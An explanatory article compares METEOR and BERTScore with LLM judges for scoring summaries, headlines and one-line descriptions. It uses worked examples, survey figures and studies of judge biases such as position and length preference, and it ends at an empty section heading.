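# Do METEOR and BERTScore agree with LLM judges on summaries and headlines?

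## The texts to be scored and the ways of scoring them

Automatic text evaluation scores machine-written text without a person reading it each time. Developers use it to compare systems and to check whether a change has made a system's output better or worse, because human readers are slow and expensive. Two approaches dominate for summaries, headlines and short descriptions. Reference-based metrics such as METEOR and BERTScore measure how closely a machine's text resembles one that a person wrote for the same purpose. The newer approach uses an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, instructed to grade the text.

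The source is the text that needs a summary or a headline, usually a news article or an encyclopedia entry. The candidate is the system's output to be scored. The reference is a summary, headline or description that a person wrote for the same source, and it stands in for a correct answer. A human rating is a grade that a person gives the candidate after reading it.

Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings in a fairly typical way for *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*. Two annotators graded each of 2,000 headlines and 2,037 news summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness (whether the text stays true to its source), and their grades were averaged. On an index where 1 means identical grades, the annotators reached 0.89 for headlines and 0.78 for summaries. An index of this kind runs high when all the grades bunch near the top, and the average headline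 got 4.41 out of 5. The headline result therefore shows that two raters rarely differ by much, but not that they would rank headlines in the same order.

### Summaries, headlines and one-line descriptions

A summary of several sentences can replace the article for a reader in a hurry. A headline has to fit on one line and make people want to read on. A one-line description only tells the reader what a thing is. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, attaches such descriptions to its entries to give context to names like Cambridge, which many places share. Wikipedia has its own version, which its short description page limits to about 40 characters. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Territory of Canada" for the article on Yukon.

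Wikidata descriptions are much shorter than news summaries. *WikiDes* (Ta, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of more than 80,000 English Wikidata descriptions, which average 4.5 words. In the same comparison, summaries average 55.6 words in CNN/DailyMail, a widely used news dataset, and 23.3 words in XSum, a news dataset of one-sentence summaries. Changing one word alters more than a fifth of an average description but under 2% of an average CNN/DailyMail summary, so any score that depends on individual words will vary sharply on texts as short as these descriptions.

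Short texts also leave the writer free to choose what to say. Wikidata's description of the House of FitzJames was "family", while Ta and colleagues' system produced "noble house founded by James FitzJames, 1st Duke of Berwick". Both are right, and most readers would probably find the machine's description more useful. But a metric that counts shared words gives it zero when "family" is the reference, because the two descriptions have no word in common.

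Headlines have the same problem in a milder form. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a community benchmark that included a small check by two professional journalists, reports that LLMs tend to put more details into a headline, whereas editors usually stress the one aspect they expect to draw readers. Two editors who pick different aspects of a story can write good headlines that share almost no words.

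More references would help, because a candidate would then need to resemble only one of several good answers. However, *References Matter* (2025) notes that most summarisation datasets have only one human-written summary per article. The benchmarks in *Be Concise and Precise* (2019), a paper on one-line descriptions of people, places and things, also have one reference per item, although the metrics it uses, including METEOR, typically rely on more than one. DUC2004, a news dataset with summaries of at most 75 characters, does have several people's summaries of the same story, and they differ widely.

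The single reference is also not always good. Šakota and colleagues offered machine-written descriptions to people editing Wikipedia in its Android app. Community graders would have reverted 15.0% of the descriptions that people wrote without being offered a machine suggestion, and 2.3% of the machine-written ones that editors had accepted. This comparison favors the machine, since editors had already rejected its worse suggestions, but the 15.0% is still a problem for anyone who treats human-written descriptions as correct answers.

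### Word overlap, embeddings and LLM judges

The simplest metrics count the words, or runs of words, that the candidate and the reference share. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, works this way, as does BLEU, which comes from machine translation. METEOR, another translation metric, also counts different forms of the same word ("floods" for "flood") and synonyms from a dictionary. It gives more weight to how much of the reference the candidate covers than to how much of the candidate appears in the reference. In the FitzJames case, METEOR might find one match, if its dictionary lists "house" as a synonym of "family". The rest of the machine's description would not raise the score.

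A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. Tokens with related meanings get similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, so a paraphrase can score well without repeating any words.

BERTScore tends to rate texts on the same subject as fairly similar, whether or not they are right. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of LLMs on Greek exams, average BERTScores for open questions all fall between 64% and 71%, while an LLM judge gave averages as far apart as 31% and 84%. The narrow range would not matter if BERTScore ranked the answers correctly, but one completely wrong mathematics answer got a BERTScore of 0.70, about the average for that exam, and a 0.0 from the judge. An exam question has a correct answer that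 settles which scorer erred, but a headline usually has no correct answer to check against.

An LLM judge is given a prompt containing the candidate, the criteria and whatever the candidate should be compared with. It returns a grade, often with reasons. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, gives adaptability as the main advantage, because a new task needs only a new prompt. The drawbacks include that small changes to the prompt can change the grades, that judges tend to favour longer texts, and that many judges are commercial models whose owners update them, so earlier grades may be impossible to reproduce. The preference for longer texts is a problem when grading headlines, which need to be short.

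In source-based judging, the model gets the article and the candidate but no reference. Other set-ups supply the reference instead of the article, or both. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025), a study of Luxembourgish, prints a prompt for grading short descriptions of Wikipedia articles that includes the article and the human-written description. The prompt reserves the top score, 1, for a description identical to the human one, and tells the model to lower the score as the meaning departs from the article or the text grows too long. The judge is therefore partly measuring similarity to the reference, as BERTScore does, and if its grades track BERTScore, some of that agreement comes from the prompt.

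Alam and colleagues built a hybrid by training small models on more than half a million grades, mostly GPT-4.1's. The resulting scorer costs little to run and always gives the same text the same score. A scorer distilled this way inherits the strengths and weaknesses of the judge's grading.

### Agreement with a judge and agreement with readers

How well a metric agrees with an LLM judge doesn't establish how well either agrees with human readers, though people often treat it as if it did.

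*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026) reviews research on code summarisation, the writing of short plain-language descriptions of computer code. In one study it covers, on commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change), three human raters and GPT-4 agreed strongly with each other, while the traditional metrics agreed only weakly with either. The review also reports that a judge's scores correlated strongly with BERTScore and much less with BLEU and ROUGE. That result alone doesn't show whether the judge or BERTScore agrees with human raters, because it compares only automatic scores.

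Two scorers can agree because they share a fault, such as favouring longer texts or relying on the same poor reference. For example, an article may report that a storm injured twelve people, while the candidate headline says that it killed twelve. Nearly every word matches a reference that has the right verb, so overlap and embedding scores stay high. An LLM judge may miss the error too, and the scorers would then agree on a headline that badly misinforms readers.

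Even if an LLM judge is decent, a metric that correlates with it may not correlate with human readers. Correlation runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in perfect step). If a metric correlates at 0.6 with a judge, and the judge at 0.6 with readers, the metric's correlation with readers can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. If both correlations are 0.8, the lower limit rises to 0.28. So a team that wants to know whether a metric matches its readers' judgments has to compare the two directly.

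Human ratings are expensive and tiring to produce, and raters can disagree, as *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined human evaluations of longer generated texts through a manual review of 284 papers and an LLM-assisted analysis of more than 1,800 others. It found that papers widely fail to report who the raters were and exactly what they rated. Without that information, a metric's agreement with human ratings means little.

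### How common each practice is

ROUGE is still the default metric for summaries. *References Matter* surveyed summarisation papers from the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of ACL, EMNLP and INLG, three conferences on language technology. It found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore, the second most common metric, in 44%. The survey covered papers with a word beginning with "summar" in the title, excluding those that were not summarisation research. Some of these papers run no experiments, so the shares among those that do are slightly higher.

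In the same survey, LLM judges work without references in 66% of cases. Comparing a metric with a judge therefore usually means comparing a score that depends on the reference with a grade that depends on the article. A good headline about an aspect of the story that the reference leaves out should get a low score from the metric and a high one from the judge, even when both work as designed.

For text generation as a whole, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers and analysed the 3,334 on open-ended natural language generation (NLG). About 95% of these use an automatic metric. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers check the judge against people.

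In a second count, *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found human evaluation steady, in 34% to 42% of papers every year since 2018. They found an LLM judge in just 224 papers from 2025. Their search patterns are strict and they describe the counts as a lower bound, so the other study's higher figure for judges is probably closer to the truth, especially as its LLM extraction matched human annotators on that question in 95% of a 110-paper sample. The disagreement over human evaluation is harder to settle because the two studies cover different sets of papers. Schmidtová and colleagues also found that 38.6% of the papers with an LLM judge report no human evaluation.

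An earlier version of the Yang study, *Order in the Evaluation Court*, measured how much likelier each metric is to appear in papers with human evaluation than in papers without it, and did the same for LLM judges. BLEU and most other common metrics were not strongly associated with either. FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency, and Distinct, a measure of varied wording, appeared mainly alongside human evaluation, while win rate and AlignScore appeared alongside LLM judges. Across all the metrics, the strength of the association with human evaluation was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the association with LLM judges (a rank correlation of 0.007).

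Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that judges and people measure different things. That seems too strong, because papers that share a metric often share a topic, and a win rate is often just a tally of the judge's verdicts. Direct comparisons are better evidence, but they are scarce. Of the 433 papers that used both a judge and human raters, 254 compared the two. In those papers, average correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the statistic, and were about 0.35 for fluency.

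## Computing METEOR and BERTScore for a headline

Suppose that a newspaper runs a story under the headline "Council approves new tram line to airport". That headline is the reference. Two systems produce candidates for the same article:

- Candidate A: "Council rejects new tram line to airport"
- Candidate B: "Airport tram link wins city backing"

The story is invented, but in it the council really did approve the line, so A is false and B is true.

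ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, counts single words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula with clipped counts, which means a word that appears once in the reference can match only once, so repeating "tram" doesn't raise a candidate's score. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the candidate contains. Precision (P) is the share of the candidate's words that the reference contains. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two.

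Candidate A, the false headline, shares six words with the reference. Both texts have seven words, so precision and recall are both 6/7 and F1 is 0.86. Candidate B has six words and shares only "airport" and "tram" with the reference, so its precision is 2/6, its recall is 2/7, and its F1 is 0.31. ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, is 0.67 for A and zero for B.

### METEOR, step by step

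Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to score machine translations. They objected that BLEU does not directly account for recall, which they saw as a measure of how much of the original sentence a translation covers. Recall makes sense for translations because they have to convey everything in the original. A headline writer chooses what to keep, so a missing reference word is much weaker evidence of a fault in a headline.

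METEOR first pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference, using each word at most once. It does this in three passes, each over the words still unpaired. The first pass pairs identical words, the second pairs words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and the third pairs words that share a synonym set in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The third pass ignores context, so it can pair two words because of a meaning that neither has in its sentence. If several pairings match equally many words, METEOR keeps the one that changes the word order least.

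For the tram headlines, exact matches (ignoring capitals) are enough to show the arithmetic. From the matches METEOR computes P and R as ROUGE-1 does, but it combines them differently:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall counts nine times as much as precision. METEOR then groups the matched words into chunks. A chunk is a run of matched words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. In candidate A the chunks are "Council" and "new tram line to airport". In candidate B, "airport" and "tram" are neighbours, but in the reference they are the seventh and fourth words, so each forms its own chunk. The number of chunks sets a penalty:

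penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

score = F × (1 − penalty)

| Step | Candidate A (false) | Candidate B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 6 | 2 |
| Precision | 6/7 = 0.857 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| Recall | 6/7 = 0.857 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| F | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Chunks | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0.5 × (2/6)³ = 0.019 | 0.5 × (2/2)³ = 0.5 |
| METEOR | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 F1, for comparison | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The gap between A and B is wider under METEOR than under ROUGE-1, because METEOR's penalty halves B's score and barely lowers A's. With only two matches, the penalty is 0.06 if the two words are adjacent in both texts and 0.5 if they aren't.

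The penalty behaves even more oddly on one-word references, which occur among Wikidata descriptions. If the reference and the candidate are both "family", there is one match in one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 and a perfect copy scores 0.5, compared with 0.999 for a perfect seven-word headline. The longer machine-written description of the House of FitzJames would score 0.26 against "family" if "house" matches it as a synonym.

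The 2005 paper is inconsistent about common words such as "to". Its worked example of chunks counts them as matches, but the experiments it describes exclude them from the exact pass. If "to" cannot match but still counts towards the headline's length, candidate A has five matches in three chunks and its score drops to 0.64.

### Which changes METEOR punishes

A scores high because the formula treats every word alike. Replacing "new" with "planned" in the reference headline leaves it true, and the result scores 0.84, the same as with "rejects". Replacing "airport" with "stadium" makes the headline false but scores slightly higher, 0.86, because the six remaining words form a single chunk. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports the same weakness in translations of emotional text, where one wrong word that reversed the sentiment lowered the score no more than one that left it unchanged.

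The weight on recall matters most for headlines, where space is short. Two more candidates, both true, illustrate this. "Council approves tram line" has perfect precision but contains only four of the seven reference words, and scores 0.56. "Council approves new tram line to airport after long and heated debate" contains all seven and scores 0.93, though five of its twelve words are not in the reference. Their ROUGE-1 scores are almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.74. Using METEOR to choose between headline systems therefore rewards length, at least until the candidate has covered the reference.

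METEOR gives word order some weight, but not much. If the reference is "Flights from New York to Florida", the headline "Flights from Florida to New York" scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1, because it contains the same words, and 0.85 on METEOR.

A different reference can reverse the result. If the newspaper had printed "City backs airport tram link", candidate B would match four words exactly and a fifth by its stem ("backing" and "backs"), and would score 0.95 to candidate A's 0.19. If a developer has both references, METEOR scores each candidate against both and keeps the higher score, which gives B 0.95 and A 0.84. The true headline, B, still comes first, but the false one is close behind.

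### Later versions and the software people run

Banerjee and Lavie chose their weights by hand. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, replaced them with three parameters tuned to match human ratings of translations. The first sets the balance between precision and recall (0.9 reproduces the 2005 formula), the second is the exponent in the penalty (originally 3), and the third is the largest possible penalty (originally 0.5). Tuning for English on ratings of accuracy and fluency together gave values of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28. With these values, the tram candidates score 0.76 and 0.21.

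*Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes version 1.5, which adds a fourth kind of match, between phrases in a table of paraphrases. The table is built from translation data, and two English phrases count as paraphrases if they translate the same foreign phrase. In English, an exact match now counts 1.0, a synonym 0.8, and a stem or paraphrase match 0.6. Content words weigh three times as much as function words such as "to". The exponent in the penalty is only 0.2, which makes the penalty large for almost any broken match. If "to" is the only function word and only exact matches count, A scores 0.44 and B 0.13.

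The false headline wins under all three sets of weights, but its score falls by almost half between the first and the last. A METEOR score therefore means little unless the version is known, and people often run the oldest one. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, the METEOR function in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, still uses the 2005 weights by default. The METEOR module from the AI company Hugging Face calls this function with the same defaults.

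Averaging is another source of mismatch. Banerjee and Lavie score a whole system by pooling the matches, lengths and chunks from all its outputs and applying the formula once. The NLTK function scores one text at a time, so its users usually average the results, which can give a different system score.

METEOR also depends on resources that many languages lack. Lavie and Agarwal had no free synonym database for French, German or Spanish, so their version matched only identical words and stems in those languages.

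### BERTScore, step by step

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) starts with an example where word matching fails. The reference is "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means the same thing but shares only one word with the reference, while "people like visiting places abroad" shares two. When only exact matches count, METEOR's 2005 formula gives the paraphrase 0.13 and the sentence about travel 0.46.

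BERTScore replaces the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. A language model called the encoder produces embeddings for the candidate and the reference separately. It splits rare words into pieces, and it gives "line" in a tram headline a different embedding from "line" in a story about fishing.

The metric next compares every candidate token with every reference token. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction: 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For a candidate of two tokens and a reference of three, the result might be:

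| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate token 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Candidate token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best in column | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |

Precision is the average of the highest value in each row, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Recall is the average of the highest value in each column, (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.73. F1 is 2 × 0.85 × 0.73/(0.85 + 0.73) = 0.79.

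This matching is greedy, so each token is matched with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a match. Candidate token 2 is matched with both reference token 2 and reference token 3, which METEOR would not allow. Zhang and colleagues compared greedy matching with a method that finds the best overall assignment, but that method brought no consistent improvement.

BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 can lead to different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 as the safest choice for translation, but on image captions, which are about as short as headlines, recall agreed with human ratings far better than F1 did. Anyone reporting a BERTScore should state which of the three it is.

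BERTScore can also weight tokens by rarity. Each token gets the weight −log(share of references that contain it), so among 1,000 reference headlines a token that appears in 10 weighs about 4.6 and one that appears in 500 weighs about 0.7. If reference token 2 in the small example is a common word with weight 0.5 and the other two weigh 2 each, recall rises from 0.73 to (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8)/4.5 = 0.81. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped on captions but not consistently on translations, and the software leaves it off by default. The weights are unreliable on a small test set because they are based on word counts from that set's own references.

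### Where similar meanings go wrong

BERTScore's embeddings often work as Zhang and colleagues intended. The researchers compared how human raters, BERTScore and a sentence-level version of BLEU ranked 560 translated sentences by similarity to their references. One reference was the headline "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs", and the translation read "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000". Human raters ranked it 119th, BERTScore 39th and BLEU 441st. BERTScore also handles reordered words better than METEOR. On 667 question pairs, many of which swap words as in the flights example, the researchers measured how often a true paraphrase outscores a false one. Guessing would score 0.5, METEOR scored 0.53, and BERTScore scored 0.69.

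BERTScore can miss factual errors. One translation in the same set changed a lack of German to a lack of English. Human raters ranked it 558th of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 131st.

*Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) explains that opposites tend to appear in the same contexts, so an encoder that learns words from their contexts gives them similar embeddings. In its example, two sentences that differ only in "happiness" and "anger" get a BERTScore of 0.85. "Approves" and "rejects" are the same kind of pair, since both appear in reports of council decisions on tram lines.

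BERTScore can also miss changed numbers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for harmful edits that don't lower the score as they should. In one of them, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. Because the search was designed to find failures, this example doesn't show how often they occur. Negation has been tested more systematically. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews two earlier studies in which BERTScore stayed high after a sentence was negated.

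If candidate A's six shared words match perfectly and the two verbs have a similarity of only 0.5, the average is 6.5/7, or about 0.93. The real score would be somewhat lower, because the changed verb also shifts the embeddings of its neighbours. But candidate B has only two shared words, so it would need nearly perfect paraphrases everywhere else to score higher. BERTScore would very probably rank the false headline first, as METEOR does.

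### Why raw scores bunch together

Whether the 0.85 for "happiness" and "anger" is a strong match depends on what unrelated texts score. Cosine similarity can in theory run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed a much narrower range. They suggested that the geometry of the embeddings may be the reason: the encoder's embeddings point in broadly similar directions whatever the words mean. Greedy matching raises scores further, since each token keeps only its best similarity.

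Their remedy is to measure the floor and subtract it. For each language and encoder they paired a million sentences with randomly chosen other sentences from a large crawl of the web, averaged the BERTScores, and called the result the baseline, b. The rescaled score is

(score − b) / (1 − b)

so that an average pair of unrelated sentences gets about 0 and a perfect match gets 1.

The documentation for the official *BERTScore* software on PyPI, Python's package index, gives two F1 scores for the same English example texts, 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled. These imply a baseline of about 0.83, which is the average score for unrelated sentences with the default English encoder. Nearly all the useful information therefore lies between 0.83 and 1. According to an early PyPI release note, good and bad examples get very similar scores, although they are ranked in the right order.

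The baseline differs a lot between set-ups. Zhang and colleagues scored one system that translated into English at a raw F1 of 0.943 and one that translated into German at 0.867, but both rescale to 0.66. The German figures imply a baseline near 0.61. A raw 0.85 would therefore rescale to about 0.11 with the English encoder and 0.61 with the German set-up. The scores in the Greek exam study are hard to interpret for the same reason.

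Rescaling doesn't change rankings within one language and encoder, because it only stretches the scale. It makes scores easier to read and averages across languages less misleading, but it doesn't help the metric distinguish "approves" from "rejects". The baseline comes from unrelated sentences, whereas competing headlines all describe the same story, so even a wrong headline will usually score well above zero.

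### The choice of encoder and language

The default encoder for English is RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers that each produce embeddings, and the software uses those from layer 17. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for each encoder that agreed best with human ratings of translations, and middle layers tended to agree better than the last ones. These defaults were not tuned for headlines. The package's PyPI page now recommends a different encoder, DeBERTa, for closer agreement with human ratings, but RoBERTa remains the default, so two teams that both follow the documentation can get different scores.

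According to the page, the score may also change with a different version of the library that runs the encoder or a different program for splitting text into tokens. With RoBERTa, even a double space adds a token. The software therefore prints a code that records the encoder, layer, weighting and version, for researchers to report. The default encoders accept about 510 tokens and the software cuts off anything beyond that, but headlines are too short to be affected.

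For most languages other than English, BERTScore uses one multilingual encoder that covers 104 languages. Zhang and colleagues warn that its results are less stable for languages with little training text. BERTScore's weakness on negation also varies by language. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, negating a text lowered the score markedly in Tamil and Telugu and much less in the others. A developer who has checked the metric on Hindi headlines cannot assume it behaves the same way in Tamil.

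### Facts that the reference leaves out

METEOR and BERTScore take only the candidate and the reference as input, not the article. Suppose the article says that the tram line will cost €400 million, a detail that the reference omits. "Council approves €400m tram line to airport" is accurate and "Council approves €900m tram line to airport" is badly wrong, but METEOR gives both 0.84 because each has one word that the reference lacks. BERTScore might score them slightly differently, but the difference would depend on how close each token's embedding is to those in the reference, not on the true cost.

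Errors in the reference cause the opposite problem. If the newspaper had printed "rejects" by mistake, candidate A would get nearly full marks for repeating the error. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation metrics, planted various kinds of error in human references. Most kinds caused BERTScore little trouble, but when the error was a swapped name, BERTScore was higher with the corrupted reference than with the clean one in about 95% of cases. Metrics trained on human ratings were much less prone to this, and metrics that use no reference cannot be affected.

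## Grading the same headline with an LLM judge

METEOR and BERTScore need two texts and a formula. An LLM judge also needs instructions, and every choice in those instructions can change the grade. For the tram story, a short prompt might read:

> You will read a news article and one headline for it. Grade the headline for faithfulness only.
>
> 5: the article supports everything in the headline.
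> 3: the main point is right, but one detail is wrong or absent from the article.
> 1: the headline contradicts the article's main point.
>
> Ignore style and length. First quote the sentence in the article that supports or contradicts the headline. Then write the grade, a whole number from 1 to 5, on the last line.
>
> Article: [text of the tram story]
> Headline: Council rejects new tram line to airport

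A capable judge should give this headline, candidate A, a 1 and candidate B, "Airport tram link wins city backing", a 5. METEOR ranks them the other way round, with 0.84 for A and 0.14 for B.

### What the judge reads

This prompt is source-based, so the judge can check details that the reference omits. "Council approves €400m tram line to airport" should get a 5, and the same headline with €900m should get a 3. If the reference replaces the article, the prompt no longer mentions the cost, so the judge can't tell which amount is right and may accept both or mark both down as unsupported. It would still catch candidate A, because "rejects" also contradicts the reference.

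Giving the judge both texts, the obvious compromise, can work badly. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in 310 news summaries whose sentences people had already labelled, changing only the material in the prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences that it left alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

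| Supplied with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.57 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.55 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.77 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.62 |

Giving the judge the reference alone did not help, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the reference being only one of many acceptable summaries, so the judge treats a true sentence as unsupported when the reference doesn't cover it. This should apply even more to headlines, which leave out nearly everything. Repeat runs gave nearly the same figures, but the experiment used a single judge and a single dataset, and it tested finding errors, not grading.

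References work better when a question has one right answer. On short factual questions, the same judge reached 0.92 with the reference answer and 0.85 with the background text.

Access to the source also mattered more than the choice of model. On 1,100 claims, Kumar and colleagues found that three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The judge may not need the whole document. In a test on answers to questions, using only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the errors found, with slightly more false alarms. This shortcut could work for checking a headline's faithfulness but not its relevance, because the judge has to read the whole story to know its main point.

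A reference can also lead a judge to favour answers that resemble it. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on pairs of answers to general tasks such as coding and open questions. References raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. They then had a model rewrite the worse answer in each pair to exploit the reference while keeping the answer's meaning. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the reference raised accuracy by 4.7 points on the original pairs but lowered it by 1.7 points on the rewritten ones. In separate tests on mathematics and creative tasks, judges favoured texts that copied the reference's format or approach, even when the approach was inappropriate.

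Some prompts explicitly require this behaviour. The Luxembourgish prompt, for example, reserves a 5 for descriptions that match the reference. If the tram prompt did the same for headlines, candidate B would lose marks for its different wording and the €400m headline for its extra detail. METEOR lowers their scores for the same reasons, so the prompt would cause part of the judge's agreement with METEOR. To learn whether METEOR tracks a headline's quality, a developer has to compare it with a judge that has not seen the reference.

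### A grade or a choice between two

The tram prompt asks the judge to grade a headline on a scale. The alternative is to show the judge two headlines and ask which is better. Grading takes fewer calls, since ten headlines for one article need ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if each pair appears in both orders. Grades can also show that every candidate is bad, while a comparison produces a winner even when both headlines are false.

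An LLM judge separates texts of similar quality better when it compares them in pairs than when it grades each one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of comparisons were ties. The researchers then showed the same model 7,000 matched pairs and allowed it to answer "tie", which it did 3.9% of the time. Of the 3,662 pairs that had tied on grades even though one answer was better, it now chose a winner in 97.9% and the correct winner in 78.5%.

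*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates pairs with equivalent content, where a tie is correct, from pairs with a moderate difference in quality, where a tie means that the judge can no longer distinguish them. "City backs airport tram link" and candidate B mean the same thing, so a judge should be allowed to call them equal, but a tie between candidates A and B would be a failure.

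### Both orders

LLM judges often favour a text because of its position in the prompt. The standard check is to ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and compare the answers. If the judge picks the same headline both times, that headline wins. If it picks the same position both times, the pair has no winner. If it answers "equal" both times, the pair is a tie.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. Four models wrote the summaries, limited to about a tenth of each article's length, and four judges compared every pair. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

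In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, judges favoured the summary next to the article, meaning the first one when the article came first and the second when it came last. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary by 52 to 1 with the article first, and the second by 3.6 to 1 with the article last. The pairs that flipped were barely more alike than those that didn't. Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they find little difference in quality, and the summaries in their study were close paraphrases of similar length. Competing headlines for the same story are often just as similar.

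The order of the texts also affects judges other than these four. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second text in both orders for 794 pairs and the first text in both orders for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second text both times for 68 pairs and the first for 38. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs led to inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the small model Llama 3 8B.

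Evaluators then need a rule for pairs where the two orders disagree. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if both orders agree, and otherwise picks a winner at random. That suits a tournament, which has to produce a winner. Recording a tie is better for comparing a judge with a metric, because random winners would push the measured agreement towards chance.

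Changing the prompt can reduce the number of such pairs. Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations. The study did not compare the verdicts with human preferences, so they could be consistent but still wrong.

### One overall score or several criteria

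A single overall score is easy to compare with a METEOR score, but it can hide a serious fault. For example, a judge might give headline A, which reverses the news, a 1 for faithfulness and a 5 each for relevance and fluency, while headline B, which is accurate, gets a 5, a 4 and a 4. The averages are 3.7 and 4.3, so A looks only slightly worse than B. With separate scores, an editor can reject any headline that fails on faithfulness, whatever its other scores.

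The criteria for evaluating summaries are fairly settled. *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque* (Barnes, Perez and colleagues, 2025) uses coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content and nothing else). It adds a fifth, how well a summary answers who, what, when, where, why and how. Headlines don't need coherence or the fifth criterion, because a single line has no sentences to connect and readers don't expect it to answer all six questions.

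Length matters a great deal for headlines, and it is better checked by a program that counts words or characters. Judges can strongly prefer longer texts. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was only 13 to 14 words longer on average. After they cut the gap to about one word, the longer summary won 57%.

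Putting all the criteria in one prompt saves calls, but Li and colleagues describe a halo effect, in which judges give similar grades on every criterion. Separate prompts reduce that risk. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked two judges about one criterion at a time. The judges' grades on different criteria were nearly as distinct as those of expert raters and far more distinct than those of crowd workers, who gave much the same grade on every criterion. But the judges did not group the criteria as the experts did. One judge, Gemma 3, tended to grade coherence and fluency alike, while the experts' grades for those two tended slightly in opposite directions.

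### G-Eval and repeated runs

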